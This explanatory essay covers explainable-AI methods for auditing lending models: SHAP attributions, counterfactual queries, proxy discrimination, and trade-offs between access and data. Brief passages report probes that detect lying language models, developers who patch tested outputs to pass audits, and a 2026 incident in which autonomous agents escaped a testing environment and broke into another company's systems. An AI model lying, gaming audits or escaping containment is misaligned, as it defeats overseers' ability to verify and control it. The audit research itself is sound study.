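# Explanations as a Tool for Auditing AI Systems, and the Case for Explanations Built for Each Field

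## What an AI audit checks and what an explanation can add

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system against stated criteria, with the aim of holding someone to account for it. Lenders and employers use AI systems to score people, and an audit is one way to find out whether such a system follows the rules. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field of research that develops methods for making the workings or outputs of AI systems understandable to people. An auditor who must decide whether a lender's model uses ethnicity would like to know how the model arrives at its scores, and XAI researchers have built many tools meant to show this. But the auditor also has to reach a verdict and defend it, and it is less clear whether the tools are adequate for that.

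### The parts of an audit

AI auditing takes its vocabulary from older kinds of auditing. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining evidence and judging how far the audit criteria are met. The criteria are a set of requirements, and the evidence must be relevant to them and verifiable by others. The auditor compares the evidence with the criteria, records findings of conformity or nonconformity, and bases an overall conclusion on the findings.

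ISO wrote this for management systems, the policies and processes an organisation uses to pursue its objectives, but the parts also apply easily to a loan model. The criterion might be that a protected feature, such as ethnicity, does not change the decision. The evidence might be the model's scores for pairs of applications that differ only in that feature. Someone independent of the team that built the model has to compare the scores and say whether the lender complies.

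For AI, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, require an audit to have an identified target and accountability as its purpose. A study of bias in a hypothetical model that the researchers trained themselves, however careful, doesn't count. Using this definition, they collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and also looked at the work of journalists, regulators and law firms. They found that only some audits lead to the accountability the auditors hoped for, such as a redesign or a recall.

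In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis serves as a legal presumption, for example that the lender complies, and anyone who disputes it bears the burden of proof. The threshold the auditor chooses determines how often the test will fail a compliant lender or pass a noncompliant one. On this view, an explanation is additional evidence, and its value is how far it should move the auditor away from the presumption.

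Writers on AI audits agree that it matters who the auditor is, but they define the types of auditor differently. Cen and Alur call an independent auditor external if the audited organisation hires it, and third-party if the organisation does not, as with a regulator or a newspaper. Birhane and colleagues count a hired firm as internal because it has a contract with the organisation. The independent auditors that the EU's Digital Services Act requires for very large online platforms are therefore external for Cen and Alur but internal for Birhane and colleagues. The plainest division is by who carries out the audit: the organisation's own staff (internal), outsiders (external), or a public authority or a body it appoints (regulatory). The EU's notified bodies, which assess whether certain high-risk AI systems comply with the law, belong in the regulatory group.

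Internal auditors can usually inspect the model itself. But outsiders tend not to find them credible, partly because companies rarely share the audit results (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025, *Can AI be Auditable?*). Journalists instead lack access, and may have to work from whatever outputs the public can see.

Verma and colleagues also distinguish three terms that people often confuse. Transparency is the availability of information about a system's design, data and use. Explainability means making the system's technical and decision-making processes understandable to humans. Auditability is the capacity of the system and the processes behind it to be independently evaluated against set standards, which depends on things like logs and traceable data. On their account, a system can be auditable without being explainable, although explanations help. *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems*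 (2025) goes further and treats explanations as vital to auditability.

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The city's rules require figures such as the rate at which the tool selects candidates of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. An auditor can compute these figures from records of past outcomes without knowing how the tool works. So Verma and colleagues are right, at least where the criterion is about rates. Explanations start to matter when the criterion is about reasons, such as whether a certain input affected a loan decision or whether the lender can justify that effect.

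### Kinds of explanation, and what makes one trustworthy

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviews 362 publications that propose ways to measure the quality of explanations, and sorts explanations into five types. The most familiar type is feature attribution, which scores each input's contribution to an output. SHAP and LIME are the best-known feature attribution methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour around one case and takes the contributions from the simple model. SHAP divides the output among the inputs using a formula from game theory.

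A counterfactual explanation is a version of an input, ideally changed as little as possible, that would have received a different output. Dembinsky and colleagues group it with other explanations by example. Rules are if-then statements, or a small decision tree, that reproduce what the complex model does, either for all inputs or for one kind of case. Concept explanations use properties that people recognise, such as a visual pattern, instead of raw inputs such as pixels. Researchers usually extract these concepts from the intermediate stages of the model's computation. The last type is an explanation in ordinary language, which a language model may generate for its own answers.

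Other explanations describe a model's internals, including what information its components hold and what they compute. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give an example of what such an explanation could add to an audit. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. The auditor can test its answers and collect cases in which it seems to pander or seems not to. But if nobody can tell from the model's internal states whether a user has professed to be conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence than the test cases that the model won't pander in this way, because it lacks the information it would need.

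Any of these can be local, covering one decision, or global, covering the whole model's behaviour. The distinction is easy to forget when someone shows a persuasive explanation of a single case.

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. It differs from plausibility, which is how well the explanation fits what people expect, and this difference is a serious problem for auditors. Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate it with heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classification. Nobody can tell by looking at a heatmap whether the model and the method that drew the map are working. If the map highlights an odd region, the model may be relying on the wrong thing, or the method may have failed. If the map looks sensible, both may be working, or a faulty method may be hiding a fault in the model.

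Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input, the method's settings or the analyst changes in ways that should not matter. Dembinsky and colleagues divide part of stability into continuity (similar cases get similar explanations) and consistency (repeated runs give matching explanations). Stability matters to auditors in particular because ISO's principles of auditing are meant to enable auditors working independently to reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances. They can hardly do so if their tools give conflicting results.

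Coverage is the share of cases for which the available explanations hold. A rule for refused applicants with low incomes may be perfectly faithful and still leave most of the lender's decisions unexplained. Researchers have given coverage much less attention than fidelity. Of the 41 families of measures that Dembinsky and colleagues distinguish, 18 directly assess fidelity, while two assess coverage and two assess consistency. Few of the measures have a threshold for a good score. A researcher can compare two methods without one, but an auditor who must pass or fail a system has to get a threshold from another source.

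What an auditor can check also depends on access. With black-box access, the auditor sees only inputs and outputs. With white-box access, the auditor also sees the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers set during training). Casper and colleagues add what they call outside-the-box access, to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. They argue that black-box methods of explanation are often unreliable and that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access. Cen and Alur recommend black-box access as the minimum because it provides evidence about the specific system being audited, whereas one set of training data can produce many different models. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Cen and Alur grant that black-box access isn't always enough. They differ mostly on how often an auditor should ask for more.

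### One refused loan, worked through

Take a lender that approves a loan if

2 × income + 1 × years employed + 3 × neighbourhood score

comes to at least 10, with each input on a small scale of its own. An applicant has income 2, one year of employment and a neighbourhood score of 1. The total is 4 + 1 + 3 = 8, so the lender refuses. The average applicant has the values 3, 2 and 2, and a score of 14. The refused applicant is 6 points below average, and a feature attribution divides those 6 points among the inputs.

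Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP to do this. They took over the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide the winnings of a team among its players. Here the inputs are the players. Write F for the set of all inputs, and v(S) for the score one would expect when one knows the applicant's values only for the inputs in a set S. The contribution of input i is then

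φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The second bracket is the change in the expected score when one learns the value of i, given that one already knows the values in S. The first bracket is a weight: if one learns the inputs one after another in random order, it is the chance that exactly those in S come before i. So φᵢ is the average change over all possible orders.

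For the neighbourhood score there are four sets to consider.

| Inputs already known | Expected score before | Expected score after learning neighbourhood | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 11 | −3 | 1/3 |
| Income | 12 | 9 | −3 | 1/6 |
| Years employed | 13 | 10 | −3 | 1/6 |
| Income and years employed | 11 | 8 | −3 | 1/3 |

The change is the same in every row, and this is no accident. The model is linear, meaning that it only multiplies inputs by fixed weights and adds the results. If the inputs are also statistically independent, knowing one tells nothing about the others, and the expected score is the sum of wⱼxⱼ for the known inputs and wⱼμⱼ for the unknown ones, where w is the model's weight for an input, x the applicant's value and μ the average. Learning input i replaces wᵢμᵢ with wᵢxᵢ and leaves everything else alone. The change is wᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) whatever S is,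 and since the Shapley weights add up to 1, the average is the same number:

φᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − μᵢ).

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) gives the proof in full. For the refused applicant, income contributes 2 × (2 − 3) = −2, years employed 1 × (1 − 2) = −1, and neighbourhood 3 × (1 − 2) = −3. Start from the average score of 14, add the three, and the result is the applicant's 8. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. (Their own statement of the linear case gives the starting value as the model's constant term, which is zero here; the sum comes out right only from the average score.)

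They also prove that Shapley values are the only attributions that combine local accuracy with two other reasonable properties. But the theorem holds for a given v, which the analyst has to choose, and that choice can change what an auditor would conclude.

An explanation depends partly on the comparison group. If we compare the applicant with people from the same kind of neighbourhood, where the average neighbourhood score is 1, the contribution of neighbourhood becomes 3 × (1 − 1) = 0, even though neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

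Another is what to do when inputs depend on one another, as income and neighbourhood surely do. The 2019 paper then fills in each unknown input with its expected value given the known ones. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) works through linear models with normally distributed inputs and confirms that, when the inputs are independent, each one's SHAP value depends on that input alone. When they are not independent, SHAP values can mislead an auditor. Suppose the lender also feeds in an ethnicity code with a weight of zero, so it cannot affect any score. Suppose too that the applicant's ethnic group has an average neighbourhood score of 1.5 instead of 2, and that all other inputs are unrelated. Learning the applicant's ethnicity first lowers the expected score from 14 to 12.5, but learning it after the neighbourhood score changes nothing. Averaged over both orders,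 ethnicity gets a SHAP value of −0.75 and neighbourhood gets −2.25. An auditor who took the −0.75 as proof that the model uses ethnicity would accuse the lender wrongly, because ethnicity has no weight in the model.

### Four ways an explanation can serve an audit

How much any of this matters depends on why the auditor wants the explanation. There are four possible purposes, and an explanation must meet very different requirements for each.

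An auditor can use an explanation to decide where to test. Neighbourhood's contribution of −3 is the largest of the three, so the auditor starts there. Almost any explanation is good enough for this, even one of doubtful fidelity, because it isn't used as evidence against the lender. That evidence comes from the tests that follow, which the auditor needs in every instance. A misleading explanation can waste the auditor's time and, worse, leave a problem undiscovered.

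An explanation can also help show that a system uses a forbidden input. One genuine case is enough, so coverage matters little, but the explanation must be faithful to the system, as the phantom −0.75 shows. The auditor also needs to test the system itself by changing the suspect input, holding the others fixed, and seeing whether the output changes. Changing the ethnicity code leaves the applicant's score at 8, while raising the neighbourhood score from 1 to 2 lifts the applicant's score to 11 and gets the loan approved. *Who is Responsible?* (2025), a survey of responsible generative AI, proposes a more general version of this check. The auditor disturbs the inputs that the explanation singles out, compares the effect with that of disturbing a random set of the same size, and repeats the test under small changes to the input and different random seeds. The survey also recommends that auditors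 file the explanation with measures of disparity between groups and records of where everything came from. This is sound advice, since an explanation alone can't show that anyone was treated worse.

It is much harder to support a claim about the whole model, such as "No applicant's ethnicity ever changes the decision." Even if a thousand local explanations give ethnicity a value of zero, the claim could be false for the next applicant. Casper and colleagues make the general point that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system. The auditor therefore needs to know the explanations' coverage and needs evidence of their fidelity across the whole range of inputs. In practice, this usually requires white-box access or a proven fact about the model's structure. The claim is easy to check for the loan formula, because anyone who can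 read the formula can see whether it contains ethnicity. Lundberg and Lee remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. For large neural networks, Casper and colleagues call thorough analysis at scale an open challenge. An auditor who can accept a weaker claim, such as that ethnicity changes fewer than one decision in a thousand, may do better to test a random sample instead of using explanations.

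Sometimes the law requires the explanation itself. Casper and colleagues note that people in the EU who are harmed by automated decisions may have a right to an explanation, and that EU rules for large online platforms require some transparency about ranking algorithms. The audit criterion then applies to the explanation, so the auditor needs records that the right people received it, tests of whether it gives the real reasons, and some indication that the recipients could understand it. The law may not specify how good the explanation must be. Verma and colleagues observe that the EU's AI Act treats explainability as essential but offers no specific techniques for achieving it in audits. A lender that clearly and accurately explains an unlawful decision to an applicant can meet this criterion while failing another.

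### What a lending auditor needs to know

A lending auditor has to find out whether neighbourhood stands in for ethnicity and, if it does, whether the lender can justify using it. The auditor can't do much with the attribution "neighbourhood contributed −3", because no rule forbids a contribution of that size. This is true even though the attribution is as faithful as one can be. Its arithmetic is exact, the comparison group is a natural one, and an intervention confirms that the input affects the score.

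A proxy is an input that stands in for a forbidden one. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) distinguishes the claim that ZIP code is a proxy for race in lending from the claim that a credit model uses ZIP code as a proxy for race. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) build a legal test on the same distinction, in which discrimination by proxy requires both proxy capacity and proxy use. Proxy capacity is the extent to which someone could recover the protected characteristic from the input. A postcode has high proxy capacity in a city with ethnically segregated neighbourhoods. Proxy use is the extent to which the input drives the model's predictions, which the input's weight indicates in a linear model.

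The −3 is therefore evidence only of use. Capacity depends on who lives where, which an auditor cannot learn from the loan formula, even with full white-box access.

In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) define a measure for each of the two parts. Influence is the variance of one component of the model divided by the variance of the model's whole output. Association is the squared correlation between that component and the protected attribute. A model has proxy use if some component exceeds a chosen threshold on both. If the three inputs of the loan model are independent and vary equally, the neighbourhood term has an influence of 9/(4 + 1 + 9), or about 0.64. Its association is 0 in a town where neighbourhood and ethnicity are unrelated, and 0.64 in a town where their correlation is 0.8. The applicant's attribution is −3 in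 both towns, but the neighbourhood term is a proxy only in the second.

An attribution that lists inputs one at a time will also miss a proxy formed by combining them. Yeom and colleagues, who allow a component to mix parts of several inputs, describe a model in which one input has too little association to be a proxy and another has too little influence, but a mix of the two passes both thresholds.

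Researchers disagree about how to measure capacity. Sharma (2026) objects in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that correlation and similar averages miss pockets, such as a single neighbourhood where nearly everyone belongs to one group. Sharma's test looks for the most revealing region of an input and flags the input if the group's share there reaches a threshold T. A fixed threshold would treat groups unequally. To reach a threshold of 95%, a region has to multiply the odds of membership by 19 if the group makes up half the population, and by about 614 if it makes up 3%. Sharma therefore fixes the multiplier B and computes T = Bπ/(1 − π + Bπ), where π is the group's share of the population. With B at 19 and π at 3%, a neighbourhood counts as revealing once about 37% of its people belong to the group.

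*Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) uses a stricter definition of a proxy: the feature must predict the protected attribute, and the protected attribute must predict the feature. In one of its examples, a bank's loan rule depends on whether the applicant lives in either of two ZIP codes. The ZIP code reveals the applicant's race, but race doesn't reveal whether the applicant lives in one of those two ZIP codes, so the rule involves no proxy under this definition, although Sharma's test could flag the same ZIP code.

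No regulator has settled such questions with a number. Sharma quotes an earlier study of lending practice in which there was still no "concrete, crispy, guidance" on thresholds, and leaves the choice of B to the lender. That makes sense for internal review at a lender such as Upstart, where Sharma works, but an outside auditor should be slower to accept a pass mark chosen by the company being audited. The data are also weak, because lenders rarely know their applicants' ethnicity and usually estimate it, for instance from surname and address. These estimates pull each region's figure towards the average, so Sharma recommends lowering the threshold to compensate.

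Under EU law, as Weerts and colleagues describe it, whether a lender may justify using a criterion depends on how closely the criterion is linked to a protected characteristic. If the link is inextricable, as the Court of Justice found for pregnancy and sex, using the criterion is direct discrimination, which is almost always unlawful and generally can't be justified. A looser link leads to indirect discrimination, which a company can defend as proportionate. They say the corresponding US concept, disparate treatment, is much narrower and requires intent or an explicit classification, although Sharma describes lenders screening for proxies as part of disparate treatment checks. Some inputs are allowed even though they are known to be associated with a protected characteristic. Credit scores differ between demographic groups, yet Sharma reports general agreement that using them is acceptable,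 and Yeom and colleagues include an exemption for inputs whose use is a business necessity. People who know lending and its law have to decide which inputs are exempt, because the model doesn't contain that information.

The attribution here was accurate but lacked relevance. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) includes this quality among its twelve properties of a good explanation, calling it "context", or how relevant the explanation is to its user's needs. But most XAI research isn't aimed at a particular field, a criticism that *Explainable Information Retrieval in the Audit Domain* (2025) makes in discussing search tools for financial auditors. This research leads to generic explanations, such as rankings of inputs by importance, which a method produces the same way in every field. A domain-specific explanation uses the concepts, rules and known failures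 of one field, and addresses an audit criterion of that field.

In such an explanation of the applicant's refusal, the auditor might report that the neighbourhood score took 3 points off the application compared with the average, enough to turn an approval into a refusal. The auditor might add that 40% of people in the lowest-scoring neighbourhoods belong to an ethnic group that makes up 3% of the population, and that the lender defends the score as a predictor of default but has never tested a model without it. Only the 3-point figure comes from SHAP. The auditor needs population data for the ethnic comparison. To assess the lender's defence, the auditor also needs the lender's files and a view of what the law accepts as a reason.

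## A loan model: how many questions an explanation saves the auditor

A lender that won't show its model to outsiders may still let an auditor submit invented applications and see which ones the model approves. Each of these questions takes time, and the lender may limit their number, so an explanation is useful if it lets the auditor ask fewer. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) calculates mathematically how many questions an explanation can save, and finds that the number depends heavily on the type of explanation.

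### An audit as a series of queries

In their protocol, the auditor chooses an input and sends it to the provider. The provider returns the model's decision and an explanation of a type both sides agreed on beforehand. The auditor then either sends another input or stops and answers the audit question yes or no. The fewer inputs the auditor has to send, the more efficient the audit.

The auditor checks whether the model has feature sensitivity to a certain input, meaning that changing this input alone can change the decision. Two applications that differ only in ethnicity form a pair, and the pair is responsive if the lender approves one and refuses the other. The model is sensitive to ethnicity if at least one pair is responsive, and its score is the share of all pairs that are responsive. Yadav and colleagues require the auditor to always answer no if the score is zero, and to answer yes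 with probability at least 1 − δ if the score is above a tolerance ε. They guarantee nothing for scores in between, because a finite number of queries could miss the rare responsive pairs.

An auditor can meet this standard without explanations by testing random pairs. If a share ε of pairs is responsive, the chance that n random pairs include none of them is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls below δ once n reaches about (1/ε) × ln(1/δ). If ethnicity changes the decision in one pair in a thousand, the auditor needs about 3,000 pairs, or 6,000 queries, to have a 95% chance of finding such a pair.

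To do better, Yadav and colleagues borrow from active learning, in which a program chooses which examples to ask about as it learns a model. Their general auditor keeps track of every candidate model that fits the answers so far. It picks the query whose least helpful answer would still rule out the most candidates, and it stops when all the remaining candidates lead to the same verdict. Explanations can rule out candidates that the decisions alone would leave in.

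Anyone who can learn a model exactly in T queries can also audit it in T queries, since they can then compute the score. But an audit can often end earlier. For example, an auditor may find out that ethnicity has no weight without finding out how much income counts.

### One answer from the loan model

The loan formula from earlier has weights of 2 for income, 1 for years employed and 3 for neighbourhood score, with a threshold of 10. The auditor knows that the model is linear but doesn't know the weights. The auditor asks about an applicant with values (2, 1, 1), and the lender replies with a refusal and a counterfactual explanation, which here is the nearest point that the model would approve.

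The applicant's score is 8, so the change has to add 2 points. A change d adds w·d points, where w = (2, 1, 3) and w·d is the sum of each weight times the change in its input. Among all changes of the same length, the one that points in the direction of the weights adds the most. The shortest sufficient change is therefore a multiple of the weights:

d = 2w / (2² + 1² + 3²) = (4/14, 2/14, 6/14) ≈ (0.29, 0.14, 0.43).

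These numbers are in the ratio 2 : 1 : 3, so the auditor learns the ratio of all the weights from one answer. If the lender also fed in an ethnicity code with a weight of zero, the change in that code would be zero, and the auditor could conclude that the model does not use it. Correlation between inputs distorted the SHAP value of such a code, but it does not affect this explanation, because the nearest approved point depends only on the model. Yadav and colleagues prove that one query is always enough for a linear model with this kind of explanation, however many inputs the model has.

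Their proof uses ordinary straight-line distance. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) show in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that the result depends heavily on this choice. With straight-line distance, one counterfactual reveals the whole decision rule, including the threshold. This also holds for logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability.

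But suppose the lender measures distance by the sum of absolute changes. A unit of neighbourhood score adds 3 points, more than a unit of any other input, so the nearest approved point raises neighbourhood by 2/3 and leaves the other inputs alone. The auditor learns only which weight is largest. The answer would be the same whether ethnicity had no weight or a weight of 2. With this distance measure, Otto and colleagues need p + 1 counterfactuals to recover a model with p inputs, which makes five for the loan model with an ethnicity code. They need twice as many queries if the lender gives robust counterfactuals, which lie far enough inside the approved region that small changes don't undo the approval.

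An auditor who only wants to know about ethnicity needs only two questions. They submit the same application with two different ethnicity codes, 0 and 1, and compare the distances. If ethnicity has no weight, both answers are 0.67. If it has a weight of 0.5, the application with code 1 scores 8.5 and needs a neighbourhood change of only 0.5. The decisions alone would not reveal this difference, because the lender refuses both applications.

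Asking twice is also safer with straight-line distance. A lender that uses counterfactuals to advise applicants may exclude changes to ethnicity or sex, because applicants can't act on them. The counterfactual then leaves the ethnicity code unchanged whatever its weight, so an auditor who relies on one query would clear a lender that uses ethnicity.

Counterfactuals save the auditor far fewer questions if the lender reveals scores as well as decisions. Two ordinary queries that return scores of 8 and 8.5 are then enough to show that the model uses ethnicity. Counterfactuals help so much in XAudit partly because the auditor otherwise sees only approvals and refusals.

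Some auditors can't choose their queries and have to work with the explanations that real applicants received. Otto and colleagues show that these explanations also reveal the decision in other cases. If the nearest approved point is 0.67 away from the applicant, the lender must refuse everyone closer to the applicant than that.

### Anchors and decision paths

An anchor is a region around an input in which the model always or nearly always gives the same decision. For the refused applicant, the anchor might be all applicants with an income of at most 2, at most one year of employment and a neighbourhood score of at most 1. The lender does refuse all of them, but an auditor who knows that higher values never hurt an applicant could have inferred this from the original refusal.

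A provider could give only unhelpful anchors like these and still be truthful. In the worst case, Yadav and colleagues' auditor needs on the order of d × log(2C/ε) queries, where d is the number of inputs and C is a constant that depends on d. Learning a linear model without explanations takes on the order of d × log(1/ε) queries, so the anchors save essentially no queries.

Anchors did better in an experiment. Yadav and colleagues trained linear models on three public datasets on income, forest cover and credit card defaults. They drew a box of fixed volume around each query and gave the auditor up to 30 extra labelled points from the box. On the income data, the auditor estimated the weights more accurately with fewer than half the queries. But the researchers built the boxes themselves and kept only points with the same decision as the query, so these anchors contained no errors. Anchors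 from a lender's own software might save fewer queries.

Yadav and colleagues also studied decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the inputs, such as whether income is above 3, and each result determines the next test until the tree reaches a decision. The explanation is the path that the application took through the tree. If the suspect input appears on the path, the auditor answers yes. Otherwise the auditor changes an input on the path to send the application down a different branch, and queries the model again. In the worst case, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of nodes (tests and final decisions) in the tree.

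The average was far lower. Yadav and colleagues ran the audit 1,000 times on each tree, looking for gender or sex in the income and credit data and for the type of wilderness area in the forest data.

| Dataset | Depth of tree | Nodes | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 9 | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Income | 15 | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover | 9 | 383 | 2 | 13 |
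| Forest cover | 15 | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default | 9 | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default | 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of decision paths. Random testing ends when the auditor finds two different decisions, whereas the path method ends as soon as the input appears on a path. A tree can test for sex and still reach the same decision on both branches. An auditor using paths would then wrongly answer yes, so the theorem also requires that the tree have no such redundant tests.

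All the trees in the experiment also contained the input the auditor was looking for, at between 3 and 57 nodes. If a tree doesn't contain it, the auditor has to see every path before answering no with certainty, which means about 515 paths in a tree with 1,030 nodes. The averages are therefore a guide to how quickly an auditor can find that a lender uses the input, but the worst case is a better guide to how long it takes to confirm that a lender doesn't.

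### How far real lenders fit the theorems

The guarantees hold only if the auditor knows what class of model the lender uses. Otherwise, the auditor learns little from one counterfactual. Suppose the lender adds an exception to the loan formula that refuses applicants of one ethnic group whose income is above 9. The nearest approved point to (2, 1, 1) would stay the same, so the auditor would clear the lender. The one-query result doesn't conflict with Casper and colleagues' warning about finite numbers of queries, because the auditor in XAudit assumes from the start that the model is linear.

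Some lenders do use linear models. Otto and colleagues note that banks often face restrictions on nonlinear models, and that banking rules favour models that are easy to interpret. But *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops that European supervisors held with 13 banks that use AI for credit scoring or fraud detection. For credit scoring, these banks mainly used models based on decision trees. None of the banks let a model go on learning after deployment, which helps an auditor because earlier answers would lose their value if the model changed during the audit.

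A model "based on decision trees" can be a single tree or a combination of hundreds, such as a random forest. A forest decides by a vote of its trees, so no single path explains its decision. Counterfactuals still work for forests. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, used them to reconstruct both single trees and forests exactly. They request the nearest counterfactual to the centre of a region, split the region where the decision changes, and repeat this in each part until every part has only one decision. For single trees, this took orders of magnitude fewer queries than an earlier exact method that identifies the endpoint each query reaches in the tree.

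A lender's customer service couldn't answer these queries, however, because answering each one means finding the nearest counterfactual within a region the auditor chooses. If a model has ten inputs and five thresholds on each, the thresholds can also divide the possible applications into 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, cells, and in the worst case the auditor would have to query every one.

The theorems also assume that the provider's answers are true. A dishonest provider could invent them, and *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) shows that checking local explanations for consistency can take a very large number of queries.

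Even an honest provider may be unable to find the nearest counterfactual. The formula above gives it for a linear model, but *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) reports that for other models the difficulty varies greatly and in many cases is unknown. When the nearest counterfactual is too hard to find, a provider may use a shortcut that finds a nearby one instead. If the shortcut changes ethnicity needlessly, an auditor who takes the change as evidence that the model gives ethnicity weight will wrongly accuse the lender. Approximate counterfactuals still have uses. When Khouna and colleagues trained imitations of a model on its counterfactuals, approximate counterfactuals led to better imitations than exact ones, apparently because the approximate ones were more varied.

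The criterion must also be one that the auditor can check by querying the model alone. Yadav and colleagues call a property testable if any two models that agree on every input must have the same score for it. Feature sensitivity is testable, but whether neighbourhood stands in for ethnicity is not, since that depends on the town as well as the model. Their example is an auditor who suspects that postcode is a proxy for race, but with their method this auditor can only learn whether postcode affects decisions. For a linear model, the method also counts a feature as affecting decisions whenever its weight is not zero, even if the weight is so small that it changes hardly any decisions.

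Lenders have their own reason to object, because an efficient explanation reveals the model. Khouna and colleagues present their method as an attack that a competitor could use to copy a model, and Otto and colleagues treat the choice of distance as a security decision. Yadav and colleagues suggest cryptographic proofs that would let a provider demonstrate a property of its model without revealing the model. But a lender that uses a linear model discloses its decision rule once it gives out one exact straight-line counterfactual, so it gains little by refusing to show the auditor the weights.

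### Trading access for data and computing power

Explanations are one of several things an auditor can ask for. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) studies three others: access to the model's internals, the number of queries, and computing power. The researchers trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job, and tested how well it did with different combinations of the three. They measured computing power by the number of parameters in the probe, which are the values that training adjusts.

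| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Parameters in the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect whether the provider gave the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect whether a language model's reply is a lie | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | 100 to 3,000 per model | about 1,200 to 30,000 |

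For the classifiers, the lowest level of access was the prediction alone. The next was the raw score behind it, followed by the activations (intermediate results) of the hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output. For the language models, the probe started with the text of the reply, then also received word probabilities, and then hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues ran every combination 64 times and drew level curves, which join combinations that give equally good audits. Where a curve slopes, the auditor can make up for less of one resource with more of another.

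Queries and computing power mattered most for estimating the gap between groups. With probes of 10,000 parameters or more, extra queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while extra access reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, and the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

To detect substituted responses, the probe needed access to more than the model's predictions. Goyal and colleagues measured detection as the chance that the probe rates a random substituted response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe that saw only predictions stayed at about 0.5, however many queries or parameters it had. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost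 nothing. With this access, more queries helped up to about 100 per model.

The trade between data and access is easiest to see in lie detection, which used the same scale. The probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and the hidden layer nearest the output. Thirty times as much data almost made up for the lack of one hidden layer. With both that layer and the 3,000 transcripts, the probes reached 0.98, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. For Mistral, however, deeper layers kept helping, and extra data could replace access.

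These probes had learned from models instructed to lie, and they did much worse on other lies. With full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When a model lied by choosing a different answer in a harmful setting than in a neutral one, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More transcripts often made the results worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the hidden layers may partly reflect the instruction to lie, which would give the probe a clue that is missing from other lies. An auditor who relied on the 0.98 could therefore be badly misled about a deployed system.

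The level curves are also optimistic, because they show the best of the 64 runs as judged on the test data. The two classifier tasks used over 1,000 models with known answers to train the probe, and a real auditor of a single lender may have nothing comparable. The study doesn't measure what explanations would add. Its auditors also couldn't choose each query based on earlier answers, and much of the saving in XAudit comes from doing so.

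The results bear on the older dispute about whether black-box access is enough. Casper and colleagues think it is not. They point out that black-box tests depend on which inputs the auditor thinks to try, and that a developer who knows the tests can correct the outputs on those inputs without fixing the underlying fault. They also criticise Google for telling the European Union in 2021, without evidence, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs.

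Goyal and colleagues' results support Casper and colleagues' case for white-box access on manipulation and, up to a point, on lies. Black-box access with enough data did nearly as well as greater access on the gap between groups. But the highest level of access Goyal and colleagues tested only let the auditor view the model's activations. Casper and colleagues also argue for white-box access because it lets auditors search for failures using the model's gradients, which show how small changes to an input would affect the output, and retrain the model to check for dormant harmful abilities. Goyal and colleagues tested neither, so their curves may understate the value of full access.

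The loan model shows that the line between black-box and white-box access is also less sharp than the dispute suggests. An auditor who formally has only black-box access but receives an exact counterfactual as an explanation effectively has the model's weights.

Companies resist access mainly because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run white-box tests remotely without being able to copy the model, or giving them full access in a secure room on the company's premises, backed by confidentiality agreements like those in financial auditing. But being on the premises doesn't guarantee access. Goyal and colleagues describe how, in 2026, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices after its autonomous agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers had to keep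 to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

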